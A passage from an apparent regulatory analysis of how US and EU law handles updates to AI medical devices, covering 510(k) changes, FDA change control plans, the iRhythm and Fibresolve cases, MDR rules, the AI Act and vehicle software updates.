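The manufacturer compares each modified device with the most recently cleared version, not with the last version it shipped. The FDA asks for this partly because small changes can add up. Once their combined effect reaches the legal threshold, the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k), even if no single change would have required one. The manufacturer must also assess simultaneous changes separately and together.

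If one change in a batch needs a new clearance and the others can work without that change, the company can release the others immediately. The new 510(k) should still describe them if the first submission contained that kind of detail. The FDA therefore sees much of what has changed since the last clearance, and the newly cleared version becomes the baseline for assessing later changes.

### A retrained image classifier

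Suppose a manufacturer has clearance for software that flags chest X-rays with a possible tumour, and it retrains the model on newer images. Sensitivity, the share of X-rays with tumours that the software flags, rises from 90% to 94%. Specificity, the share of tumour-free X-rays that it leaves unflagged, falls from 92% to 88%. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is common.

In 10,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a tumour, the new version finds 94 tumours instead of 90 but raises 1,188 false alarms instead of 792. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens next. Four more people may get early treatment, but 396 more get a false alarm that could lead to further scans or a biopsy, and radiologists may start to trust the flags less.

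The cybersecurity exit does not apply. Nor does the exit for restoring a specification, even if the manufacturer retrained the model because it had become worse at reading images from new scanners. The change did not *solely* restore the cleared performance, since specificity is now lower. Whether the change creates new or modified risks that require a clearance is arguable. Missed tumours and false alarms could both cause significant harm, and the retraining changed how often each occurs, but the manufacturer could reply that the cleared device already controls both risks because a radiologist reads every image. The question about risk controls is also arguable, and depends on whether the extra false alarms call for a new warning or a second check.

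The question about clinical performance decides this case. Detecting tumours is the intended use, and the FDA gives a nearly identical example, in which a manufacturer enhances an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care and so alters its sensitivity and specificity. The FDA says this change needs a new 510(k). If the tumour detector's manufacturer retrained it to catch significantly more cases, that intent probably also requires one. The answer would be the same if the manufacturer had only lowered the score at which the software flags an image, because that can produce the same trade-off and the flowchart depends on effects rather than on which part of the software changed.

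Smaller shifts are harder to judge because the FDA gives no number of percentage points at which a change in sensitivity becomes significant, and its guidance on software changes does not discuss retraining. If the test set contains only 100 tumours, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the manufacturer could not tell a two-point drop from noise. Because the rule concerns what *could* happen, this uncertainty should count against the manufacturer, since a small test that detects no change is weak evidence that there was none. A manufacturer that wants to retrain every few months has good reason to ask the FDA to authorise the changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

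### The manufacturer's own note

The manufacturer decides whether a change needs a new 510(k). If it concludes that the change does not, it writes down its reasons in what the industry calls a "letter to file", keeps this in its own records and releases the change. The FDA does not receive a copy or approve the decision, but the manufacturer must show the records to an FDA investigator who requests them.

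The FDA defends the arrangement on the grounds that its quality rules apply to every design change, even a bug fix or a "tweak", and require the manufacturer to review, test, approve and document it. For many changes, the agency thinks this gives reasonable assurance of safety. Since February 2026 the rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to the previous requirements. As with self-assessment under the AI Act, the weakness is that the company judging the change also wants to release it.

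### iRhythm's heart monitor

The company iRhythm sells the Zio AT, a patch that patients wear on the chest for up to 14 days. During that time, it records the heart's electrical activity and transmits possible arrhythmias, or abnormal rhythms. The FDA had cleared it for long-term monitoring of patients who were not in critical care. The FDA inspected the company in July and August 2022 and sent it a *Warning Letter* (2023) in May 2023.

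The letter covered both parts of the legal test. On intended use, iRhythm had marketed the device for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring". The FDA considered these patients a new population, because people at high risk of a life-threatening arrhythmia need a response in time to prevent injury or death. iRhythm offered to drop "high-risk" and write "near real time cardiac event monitoring" instead. The FDA rejected the change because the new phrase still implied the same use.

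The FDA found that iRhythm had changed hardware and firmware (the software built into a device) in ways that raised new risks. The company had also adjusted an algorithm in September 2019. Its summary stated that nothing in the algorithm had changed that "would significantly affect any clinical outcome". The regulation sets a stricter test, which is whether a change *could* significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA replied that the change could lead to missed or wrongly detected arrhythmias, and that iRhythm needed clinical validation data from patients to show that performance had held up. The FDA applied its general guidance on device changes, although that guidance refers software changes to a companion document. Both use the same legal threshold, and applying the software flowchart's question about clinical performance would very likely have led to the same result.

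The letter's most alarming finding was that the device stopped transmitting after 100 events triggered by the patient or 500 detected automatically, and its instructions did not tell doctors or patients about this limit. The FDA found complaints dating back to at least 2019, including two deaths and significant arrhythmias that the company had not reported to physicians. The FDA treated the limit as a failure of labelling and quality control, so the deaths are not evidence that the uncleared algorithm change hurt anyone. But they do suggest that the company was not good at noticing its own problems, which is worrying in a system that relies on companies to judge their own changes.

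Legally, the changes made the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA warned that it could seize products, seek an injunction or impose fines. Instead, in October 2024, five years after the algorithm adjustment, the FDA (2024) cleared the patch and its wireless gateway with the modifications iRhythm had made since the previous clearance. iRhythm (2024) confirmed that it had originally made these changes by letter to file and that the device was still on sale.

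The summary published with the clearance described the differences from the last cleared device as minor. The evidence came from laboratory tests, including tests of system performance and firmware, with no clinical testing. I don't think this vindicates iRhythm's original judgement, because the law requires a review before a change that could cause harm, even if the change turns out to be harmless. It is also unclear whether this clearance covered the 2019 algorithm change, because the FDA blacked out the algorithm's location in the published letter, and iRhythm's main analysis software has a separate clearance.

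A second clearance came nine days later, for design changes and new labelling that iRhythm (2024) said were meant to address concerns in the warning letter. The review took about nine months, from 23 January to 30 October (FDA, 2024). The device stayed on the market without these corrections during the review, and customers were to receive them in 2025. According to MarketBeat (2026), a stock market news site, the warning letter was still open in April 2026.

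The FDA continues to find devices modified without a required new clearance, sometimes through inspections of other companies. *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, describes a letter alleging that a company called BMC had significantly modified its devices without new clearances. The FDA apparently had not inspected BMC. It relied on what it had learned while inspecting React, another manufacturer involved with the same device.

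## United States medical devices: changes authorised in advance

Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer that retrains a tumour detector every few months would need a new 510(k) almost every time. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 151 days for the machine learning devices that the FDA cleared by this route in 2024, so the next version could be ready before the FDA had cleared the last one. A manufacturer can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA's version of a change plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then release changes that follow it without another submission.

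### From a proposal to a statute

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress added them to the device statute in December 2022 as section 515C, which appears in the U.S. Code as § 360e–4. If a change is consistent with an approved plan, a company needs no supplement for a device with premarket approval and no new 510(k) for a 510(k) device. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. This seems meant to stop a company from marketing a weak product on the promise of improving it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

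Section 515C covers every kind of device and, according to the webinar transcript published as the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), took effect without further rules. The guidance itself covers only devices that contain AI. The FDA issued a draft in April 2023 and the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The FDA (2025) reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. Section 515C does not mention De Novo classification, so the FDA relies on its general De Novo powers for those devices.

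Plans are optional, but a device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" if the company departs from a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA alleged the same violations against iRhythm.

### The three parts of a plan

The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes. The manufacturer must also explain how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version. A hospital might, for example, receive a model adjusted to its own patients. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go.

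The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data: how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the correct diagnosis for each case, and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. If it plans to use a test set more than once, the FDA asks how it will prevent bias, since developers learn something about the set each time they see results.
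- Retraining: which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain number of new images or a measured decline in performance.
- Evaluation: the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The manufacturer should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified one.
- Release: how updates reach users, what users are told about them, how the manufacturer will monitor performance, and whether it can return to an earlier version.

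Comparing each version with the original shows cumulative drift, and comparing it with the previous version catches a sudden drop in performance that might be missed if the new version still performs better than the original.

If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and hold the change back unless it can resolve it. Baumhardt (2025), a regulatory specialist, points out in *Small Change* on the FDA Law Blog that the final guidance lets a manufacturer test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Corrupted image files would be a fair reason. But the manufacturer makes that judgement itself, and repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

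The **impact assessment** sets out the benefits and risks of the plan. The manufacturer compares the unchanged device with a version that has each change on its own, explains how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect. Suppose the maker of the tumour detector plans to retrain its model and also to support portable X-ray machines. Retraining might improve results on hospital scanners but worsen them on portable ones, and the manufacturer would miss this if it considered the two changes separately. The assessment is a forecast, because the manufacturer writes it before making any of the changes.

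This is far more detail than the EU's AI Act requires for pre-determined changes. With a letter to file, a company judges for itself whether its change matters enough to need review. A plan leaves less room for wishful thinking, because the company instead judges whether the change met criteria that the FDA has already accepted.

### Which changes qualify

A plan is for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. They should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must be able to test them. The FDA names three types that may qualify for AI devices:

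- better performance from retraining on new data of the same kind, from the same patient population
- new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, or limited new types of input, such as the patient's age
- some changes in use, such as better performance for a subgroup of the patients whom the device already covers.

All changes authorised in advance must keep the device within its intended use, because the FDA would find it difficult to judge in advance whether the device would be safe and effective for a different use. In general, they must also stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients that the device is for. The FDA may make exceptions, for instance to name an additional compatible device.

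One of the FDA's hypothetical cases shows how strict this is. The manufacturer of an intensive care monitor has a plan to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the model detects patients' instability as well as before and can now also predict it. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because its plan contains no method for testing predictions.

A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another FDA case, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the company has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new submission.

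### Changing the plan

The FDA treats the change control plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, so changing the plan is like changing the device. It expects that revising the plan will generally have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness and so require a new submission. Without this rule, a company whose update missed an accuracy target could lower the target and release the update anyway.

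The FDA intends to focus its review on whatever has changed most, and a company may be able to use a "special 510(k)", a shorter route for changes to its own device. Baumhardt regrets that companies cannot use this route to set up a plan initially. A company that makes a significant change outside its plan must submit the modified device, and must include a plan in that submission if it wants to keep one.

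### Why later products face the older version

Under section 515C, a company that uses another device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not a version later changed under the plan. The statute gives no reason, but it is probably that the FDA has reviewed evidence about the original version, while for later versions it has seen only the manufacturer's intended changes and methods.

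The rule also prevents cumulative drift from one product to the next. Suppose the FDA clears a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, and its plan allows a loss of up to three percentage points in exchange for speed. After an update, sensitivity is 87%. If a competitor could use the updated version as its predicate and had the same tolerance, its product could have a sensitivity of 84%. Compared with the cleared version, the competitor's product could not fall below 87%. (These numbers are invented, and substantial equivalence involves more than one measure.)

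An updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it as part of a new 510(k). For that review, the FDA wants a summary of the earlier updates so that it understands how the device now performs, but it does not intend to re-examine whether changes made under the plan were adequate.

### Faster images and a new drug dose

The FDA's best worked example is a hypothetical imaging system sold together with a drug that makes tissue easier to see. The software analyses images as they come in and highlights possible cancers. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software to find them faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity do not fall below a set level.

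The manufacturer retrains the software on data collected and analysed as the protocol requires. The new version processes 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's. The manufacturer can release it without a submission but must document the change in its quality system. "Statistically equivalent" should mean that the test was large enough to rule out a loss beyond the agreed margin.

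The same manufacturer then wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The manufacturer needs to make a new submission, because the plan does not mention the dose and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new dose could alter the software's input images, so the accuracy results from the old dose might no longer apply. It could also affect the patient directly, and the FDA's recommendations on plans do not cover changes to the drug.

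### Fibresolve: a real update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors use it before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy. Its De Novo authorisation (DEN220040) included a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the first update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

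Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1. IMVARIA trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one.

The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation. None of these patients were in the training data, and 83 had the disease. Version 2 had to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, which meant showing that neither measure had dropped by as much as ten percentage points.

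| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

The thin-slice scans matter most because Fibresolve is meant to analyse them. Version 2 passed. Across all 300 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and the interval for the change in specificity ran from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7.

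The evidence that version 2 is better is much weaker than the evidence that it is not much worse. The two versions disagreed on only ten of the 300 patients, and the figures imply version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and not statistically significant. Sensitivity for the hardest cases, patients whose lungs still worked well, was 11.8% in both versions.

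A target of 30% sensitivity looks low, but Fibresolve is an aid, and patients it misses can still have the usual tests. The ten-point margin is harder to defend. On its own, it would allow a real loss in sensitivity of nearly ten points, or about eight of the 34 patients that version 1 identified, though the 30% target limits this further. Reusing the same patients allows a precise comparison, but the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them, and their data date from 2005 to 2018. The study is therefore good evidence of how the versions compare, but weaker evidence of how either performs on patients today.

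A new clinical study for such a small change would have been expensive, and the FDA might have taken months to review it. Fibresolve shows how a plan can avoid that expense and delay, though the company used its plan cautiously, making a single change and keeping the old model as a fallback.

### How many devices have a plan

Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries of all 168 machine learning devices that it authorised in 2024 and found plans in 28, or 16.7%. Of the 125 radiology devices, 15 (12%) had a plan, compared with 30% of the other devices. American companies submitted 17 of the 28 devices with plans.

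Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, count far fewer AI devices with a plan: 15 across all years up to the end of 2024. The two figures cannot both be right. The higher one is more credible because Almarie and colleagues checked each device's summary by hand.

The low share is better read as uptake under the statute and the draft guidance, because companies had submitted nearly all of the 2024 devices before the final guidance appeared that December. Almarie and colleagues see it as a sign that manufacturers are unsure how to use plans, and they may be right. The figure is also out of date. The FDA had authorised about 1,000 AI devices by the end of 2024, according to Carvalho and colleagues, and about 1,600 by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Nobody appears to have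 published a count of plans among the roughly 600 newer devices.

### Only foreseeable, testable changes

The main limit of a plan is that the manufacturer must know in advance what it wants to change and how to test it. A plan therefore suits retraining on more images of the same kind, but not an urgent repair to an unexpected fault, when speed often matters most. A plan would probably not have shortened the nine-month review of iRhythm's corrections, because the company would have had to anticipate problems with a product it believed was working.

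A company could try to get around this by writing a very broad plan, but the FDA prefers a few specific changes, and the company must show that each one can be tested. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review article, likewise says that an authorised plan does not give a company general permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

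The limit is hard to relax because an FDA reviewer can assess a planned change only if the description is specific enough to show what could go wrong. If a plan covered anything the company might later think of, the FDA would be approving the company rather than the change. Plans therefore reduce the number of reapprovals but do not eliminate them, and they help most with products whose improvements are predictable.

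### Devices based on language models

There does not seem to be a well-documented case of the FDA authorising a device based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, so there is no public example of how it would handle updates to one. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, and asked for views on assessing risk, reviewing devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. The discussion paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include companies that supply foundation models, broadly supports this framework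 in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

Some products may reach patients before the FDA has settled its approach. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a short item on a health technology website, describes a federal scheme that lets medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to follow. This is thin evidence, but if it is accurate, products in the scheme would have no authorised baseline against which to judge later changes.

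Section 515C itself would not prevent a plan for a device that uses a language model. For example, a manufacturer might build a hospital chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends how soon they should see a doctor. The chatbot runs on another company's model, and the manufacturer wants to switch to each new release. Its plan could require every new version of the chatbot to match the original on several thousand cases graded by doctors, with a strict limit on how often it tells seriously ill patients to wait.

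Writing the rest of the plan would be harder. The FDA expects a manufacturer to describe its training data and retraining methods, but the chatbot's maker may know little about either because its supplier does the training. Conversations are also harder to test, since patients can describe the same symptoms in many ways and a wrong answer may depend on an earlier exchange. A new model might also bring abilities that the manufacturer never asked for. The maker of the intensive care monitor could leave its new predictions unadvertised until the FDA had reviewed them, but patients could discover a chatbot's new abilities by asking, for instance, which medicine to take.

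The supplier may also withdraw the old model before a replacement has passed the tests. The manufacturer would then have to switch the chatbot off or use a version that its plan does not permit. To avoid this, it would need a contract that keeps the old model available long enough to finish testing or, if every replacement fails, to obtain a new clearance.

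## European medical devices: significant change and the link to the AI Act

In Europe, notified bodies, which are usually companies that charge for their work, do much of what the FDA does in the United States. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Manufacturers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves, while those of higher-class devices need a certificate from a notified body. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that software used for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is typically at least class IIa. A notified body therefore assesses almost all diagnostic AI, and the manufacturer returns to the same body when it changes the product.

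### Who must approve a change

Most manufacturers follow Annex IX of the MDR. The notified body certifies the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. For the riskiest devices, it also certifies each device's technical documentation.

A manufacturer must tell the notified body about any plan for substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. "Substantial" here is unrelated to the AI Act's term. The notified body decides whether it needs another audit and, if it approves the plan, issues a supplement to the certificate. A company that rewrote its procedure for testing retrained models would probably have to report this, even before changing any device.

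Section 4.10 of the annex requires the manufacturer to get approval for any change to the device itself that could affect its safety and performance or the conditions for its use. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Like the American rule for high-risk devices, this rule doesn't require the effect to be significant, but it is stricter because a possible effect is enough. The manufacturer still makes the first judgement, since it doesn't have to seek approval for a change that it thinks could have no such effect.

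Some manufacturers use Annex X instead, under which the notified body examines a sample of the product, called a type. The manufacturer must report any planned change to the type. Narrowing the intended purpose may need only a supplement, but extending it requires a new application.

Section 4.10 applies directly only where the notified body has certified the documentation of the individual device, which mostly means class III devices and class IIb implants. For other devices the notified body reviews samples. Under non-binding guidance from the EU's AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national representatives (MDCG, 2025), it must review at least one device per category in class IIa and one per generic group in class IIb. Changes to the remaining devices reach the notified body through its contract with the manufacturer, because Annex VII requires every notified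 body to have procedures and contract terms for assessing changes. The threshold for ordinary diagnostic software can therefore vary from one notified body to another.

### The software flowchart for older devices

The MDCG's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, 2023) contains a flowchart for software changes. CERRE suggests the guidance's lists of examples as a model for guidance on the AI Act. But the MDCG guidance covers only "legacy devices", which manufacturers still sell under certificates or declarations that predate 26 May 2021. Manufacturers may keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, as long as they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose.

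A software change is significant if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does the device get a new operating system or other component, or a major change to one?
- Does the change alter the architecture or database structure, or an algorithm?
- Does a closed-loop algorithm, which acts without waiting for the user, replace input that the user had to give?
- Is there a new user interface, medical feature, connection to other devices or presentation of data?
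- Does the change worsen the balance of benefit and risk?

A manufacturer makes a significant change if it adds a wireless connection to a glucose monitor or shows medical data in a new unit of measurement. Moving from Windows 10 to Windows 11 is significant if the manufacturer has to modify its own software to do so. A bug fix that restores the original specification, a security update, and an improvement that reduces delays are not significant. Neither is letting a doctor switch between units that the device already offered. All of these examples apply to changes that do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

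The question about algorithms matters most for machine learning, but the guidance's flowchart and text answer it differently. The flowchart treats any "change of an algorithm" as significant, while the text also requires that the change affect how the device works or is controlled and that it may alter diagnosis or treatment. None of the guidance's examples involves retraining. A retrained tumour detector would flag different patients, so it would probably meet even the narrower test. Better accuracy would not change this result, because a yes to the question about algorithms is enough to make the change significant, whatever the answer to the separate question about benefit and risk.

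The consequence of a significant change is harsher than a new 510(k). Notified bodies may not issue new certificates under the old rules, so the manufacturer must obtain a full MDR certificate before selling the changed version. It can ask its notified body to confirm in writing that a change is not significant. Otherwise, it assesses the change itself and keeps the record for the authorities. The guidance has no rule for adding up small changes, whereas the FDA expects manufacturers to consider their combined effect.

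The European approach to urgent repairs is more lenient than the American one. If a national authority has assessed and accepted a corrective action, the change generally does not count as significant, so the manufacturer keeps its old certificate. The manufacturer must still submit the repair to its notified body for review under their existing arrangements. The FDA, by contrast, usually expects a new 510(k) for a redesign that responds to adverse events.

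### One update, two tests

From 2 August 2028, an AI device that needs a notified body will also be a high-risk system under the AI Act. The notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so the manufacturer will not go through a second procedure. The manufacturer cannot assess its own compliance, as the vendor of a hiring tool can.

The medical device rules and the AI Act still have separate tests for changes. In its 2025 guidance, MDCG 2025-6, the MDCG answered the question of whether the tests would be aligned by calling substantial modification an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act. It left the rest of the answer to the Commission's guidelines on modification, which have not yet been issued. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a commentary on the guidance, concludes that manufacturers need two explicit tests.

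| | MDR, Annex IX, Section 4.10 | AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | The change could affect safety and performance, or the conditions for use | The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the intended purpose |
| Is a planned change exempt? | The regulation has no such exemption | Yes, if the initial assessment covered it |
| What follows | A new conformity assessment or a supplement to the certificate | A new conformity assessment |

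The second row causes the most difficulty. MDCG 2025-6 tries to resolve this for devices that continue to learn after release. It restates the AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes, then adds that such a change "therefore" should not count as a change to the certified device under Section 4.10 either.

The MDCG's inference from the AI Act's exemption is weak. The exemption shows that lawmakers did not want a second AI Act assessment for planned learning, but it does not show that the same change could never affect a patient's safety. Guidance also cannot amend a regulation. The best argument for the MDCG's reading is the practical one that the notified body has already reviewed the change as part of the certified design and would gain little by approving it again.

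### A recalibrated risk score

Extending CERRE's hospital example shows the conflict. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of surgery, and that the software is a class III device, so Section 4.10 applies directly. At the first assessment, the manufacturer filed a plan to recalibrate the model every year on recent patients, using the same inputs. Under the plan's acceptance criteria, the model must rank patients by risk at least as well as before, and predicted deaths in each age group must stay within 10% of actual deaths.

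After one recalibration, the new version meets both criteria. The old version had overestimated the risk for patients over 80, because surgery has become safer for them. It put 300 of 1,000 such patients in the high-risk group, while the new version puts 180 there (these numbers are invented). The other 120 will now get looser alarm settings on the ward.

Under the AI Act, the manufacturer has a good case that it planned the change. Under the MDR, the change could clearly affect safety, because 120 in every 1,000 patients receive less cautious care. Staff get fewer false alarms and have more time for patients in real danger if the new estimates are right. But if they are wrong for some group the criteria did not single out, such as frail patients with kidney disease, those patients lose protection. The manufacturer needs its notified body's approval, though a supplement to the certificate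 would probably be enough.

A manufacturer that retrains its model offline once a year could try to rely on MDCG 2025-6, but that answer concerns devices that continue to learn. If the exemption covers only continuous learning, a model that adjusts itself on the ward would avoid the approval step, while a model that engineers test before each release would still have to go through it. That result would be hard to justify as patient protection. If the exemption covers all planned changes, it would remove much of what Section 4.10 requires. Until a court or the legislature settles the matter, a cautious manufacturer would ask the notified body to state in writing which changes under the plan need no further approval.

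The opposite conflict can also occur. If the manufacturer saves storage by having the software record less about each prediction, this might affect compliance with the AI Act's logging requirements without affecting the device's safety or performance.

### Older devices and the two deadlines

Both laws exempt older products from their new requirements until the design changes significantly. The device exemption has an end date for everyone, while the AI Act's has none for private users. The two exemptions will overlap for only five months, from when the AI Act's duties begin until the end of 2028, when the last legacy devices can no longer be sold. The most detailed official flowchart for European software devices will therefore be nearly obsolete when manufacturers first need to apply both tests.

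MDCG 2025-6 predates the AI Act's new timetable, and its answer on older devices may also be out of date. The MDCG reasoned that each item is placed on the market separately, so a unit sold after the deadline must comply even if the manufacturer has sold the same model for years. Recital 39 of the 2026 amending regulation exempts such units. It probably carries more weight than the MDCG's answer because it is more recent and comes from the legislature.

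### The proposed reform

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December, would amend the MDR and the related regulation on diagnostic tests. Manufacturers had complained that complying with the rules was slow and expensive, and some had delayed or withdrawn products.

Under the EU's 2025 proposal, notified bodies would have to sort changes after certification into three groups: changes that the manufacturer can make without telling them, changes that it must report but can make without approval, and changes that need approval first. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), a law firm's note, adds that the notified body and the manufacturer should agree on a change plan "where appropriate". According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices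 regulation*, the manufacturer could then make the agreed changes to its devices or quality system without fresh approval. Such a plan would give the recalibrated risk score a clear basis in device law. The proposal also suggests that MDCG 2025-6 did not settle whether planned changes fall outside Section 4.10, since the MDR would hardly need change plans if they already did.

The benefits might take time. The three groups would go into Annex VII, which contains requirements for notified bodies rather than manufacturers. Baker McKenzie points out that each notified body would first have to update its definitions, procedures and contracts. The FDA reviews all American plans, but in Europe a manufacturer refused by one notified body might find a more lenient one.

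Other parts of the proposal would give notified bodies fewer chances to notice cumulative drift. MDR certificates now last at most five years, and the notified body has to look at the whole device again when it renews them. Casus Consulting's *MDR IVDR reform proposal COM(2025)1023* reports that certificates would no longer expire and that periodic reviews, scaled to the device's risk, would replace renewal. Notified bodies could also audit manufacturers every two years instead of every year where this is justifiable. Drift would be more likely to go unnoticed if the periodic reviews compared the device only with its state at the last review and not with its original baseline.

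The proposal would also make class I the default for medical software. Software that stayed in class I would not need assessment by a notified body, so it would fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category for devices. Freyer and colleagues expect little software to stay in class I, because the proposed wording would still put most of it in class IIa or above.

### How the AI Act would apply to devices

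The Commission also proposed moving the device regulations from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which already covers vehicles. The AI Act's high-risk obligations would then no longer apply directly to devices, which would probably leave manufacturers with only the MDR's test for changes.

In the amending regulation of July 2026, Parliament and the Council kept devices in Section A but allowed the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. Freyer and colleagues stress that relief is not automatic. If those acts only remove duplicate paperwork, manufacturers will still face two tests for every update. Devices could still move to Section B as part of the device reform.

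The reform is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has adopted a position that largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text, and Freyer and colleagues think adoption is likely in 2027 or 2028.

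### Changes that nobody can predict

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome change plans but consider them a partial solution. As with the FDA's plans, a manufacturer must foresee its changes, which makers of innovative AI often cannot do. They add that American experience shows a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. They also report that the cost of reapproval often leads manufacturers to sell a fixed model.

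This criticism is right about the limit but less helpful on how to overcome it. Freyer and colleagues want the Commission and the MDCG to define what evidence and monitoring a manufacturer needs for software changes outside an agreed plan, and which of those changes should trigger reassessment. That would make unplanned changes quicker to classify, but the manufacturer would still have to test them, and a notified body would still have to review the risky ones.

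Some changes are hard to fit into either test. Freyer and colleagues mention AI agents that look up medical literature in PubMed, a public database that grows every day. Such an agent could recommend a different treatment in March than it did in January, even if its maker changed nothing. A plan could limit which sources the agent consults and require regular tests on a fixed set of cases, but it could not list articles that have not yet been published.

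Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, warn that when a device uses another company's model, the supplier may retrain the model and so change how the device behaves in clinical use without any action by the hospital. The AI Act requires the supplier to give the device maker information, but a maker may have little power to enforce this against a supplier outside the EU. Khan and Saeed recommend making the documentation a condition of the purchase contract. The contract could also require advance notice of each new version.

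## Vehicles: software updates under type approval

Unlike the AI Act and the device rules, vehicle law has a binding regulation devoted entirely to software updates. UN Regulation No. 156 took effect in January 2021, and the EU has required new cars to comply with it since July 2024. It comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which belongs to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) but has members outside Europe, such as Japan. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation accept each other's approvals under it. The United States does not take part in this arrangement.

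### Revision, extension or new approval

When a carmaker reports a change to an approved type, the authority can respond in three ways under the EU's vehicle regulation of 2018:

- Revision: the records change, but nobody needs to repeat any inspections or tests.
- Extension: further inspections or tests are necessary, information on the certificate itself has changed, or new legal requirements have come to apply to the type.
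- New approval: the changes are too large for an extension, so the authority refuses to amend the old approval and the maker has to apply again.

The authority may also find that there is nothing to amend because the existing documents still describe the changed vehicle.

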